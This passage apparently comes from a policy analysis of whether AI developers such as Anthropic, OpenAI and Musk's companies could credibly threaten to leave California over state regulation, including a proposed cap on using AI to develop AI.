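| Billionaire tax, 2026 | Billionaires moved their homes | States without an income tax, such as Florida and Texas | Yes, for those who left before 1 January 2026 |

The leading developers have mostly made expensive commitments to California. Anthropic's 13-year lease in San Francisco and OpenAI's new offices in Silicon Valley would make a threat to leave from either company less believable. Musk's threats deserve more attention, since he has moved two companies' headquarters to Texas.

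A developer's threat to leave could also become more credible without the developer intending it. Anthropic leased its large Manhattan building to grow, but it could also move researchers there if California restricted their work. If legislators rewrote the proposed cap on using AI to develop AI as a rule about research done in the state, moving those researchers could free the company from it. Officials would then have good reason to take a threat to move them seriously, at least until New York adopted a similar cap.
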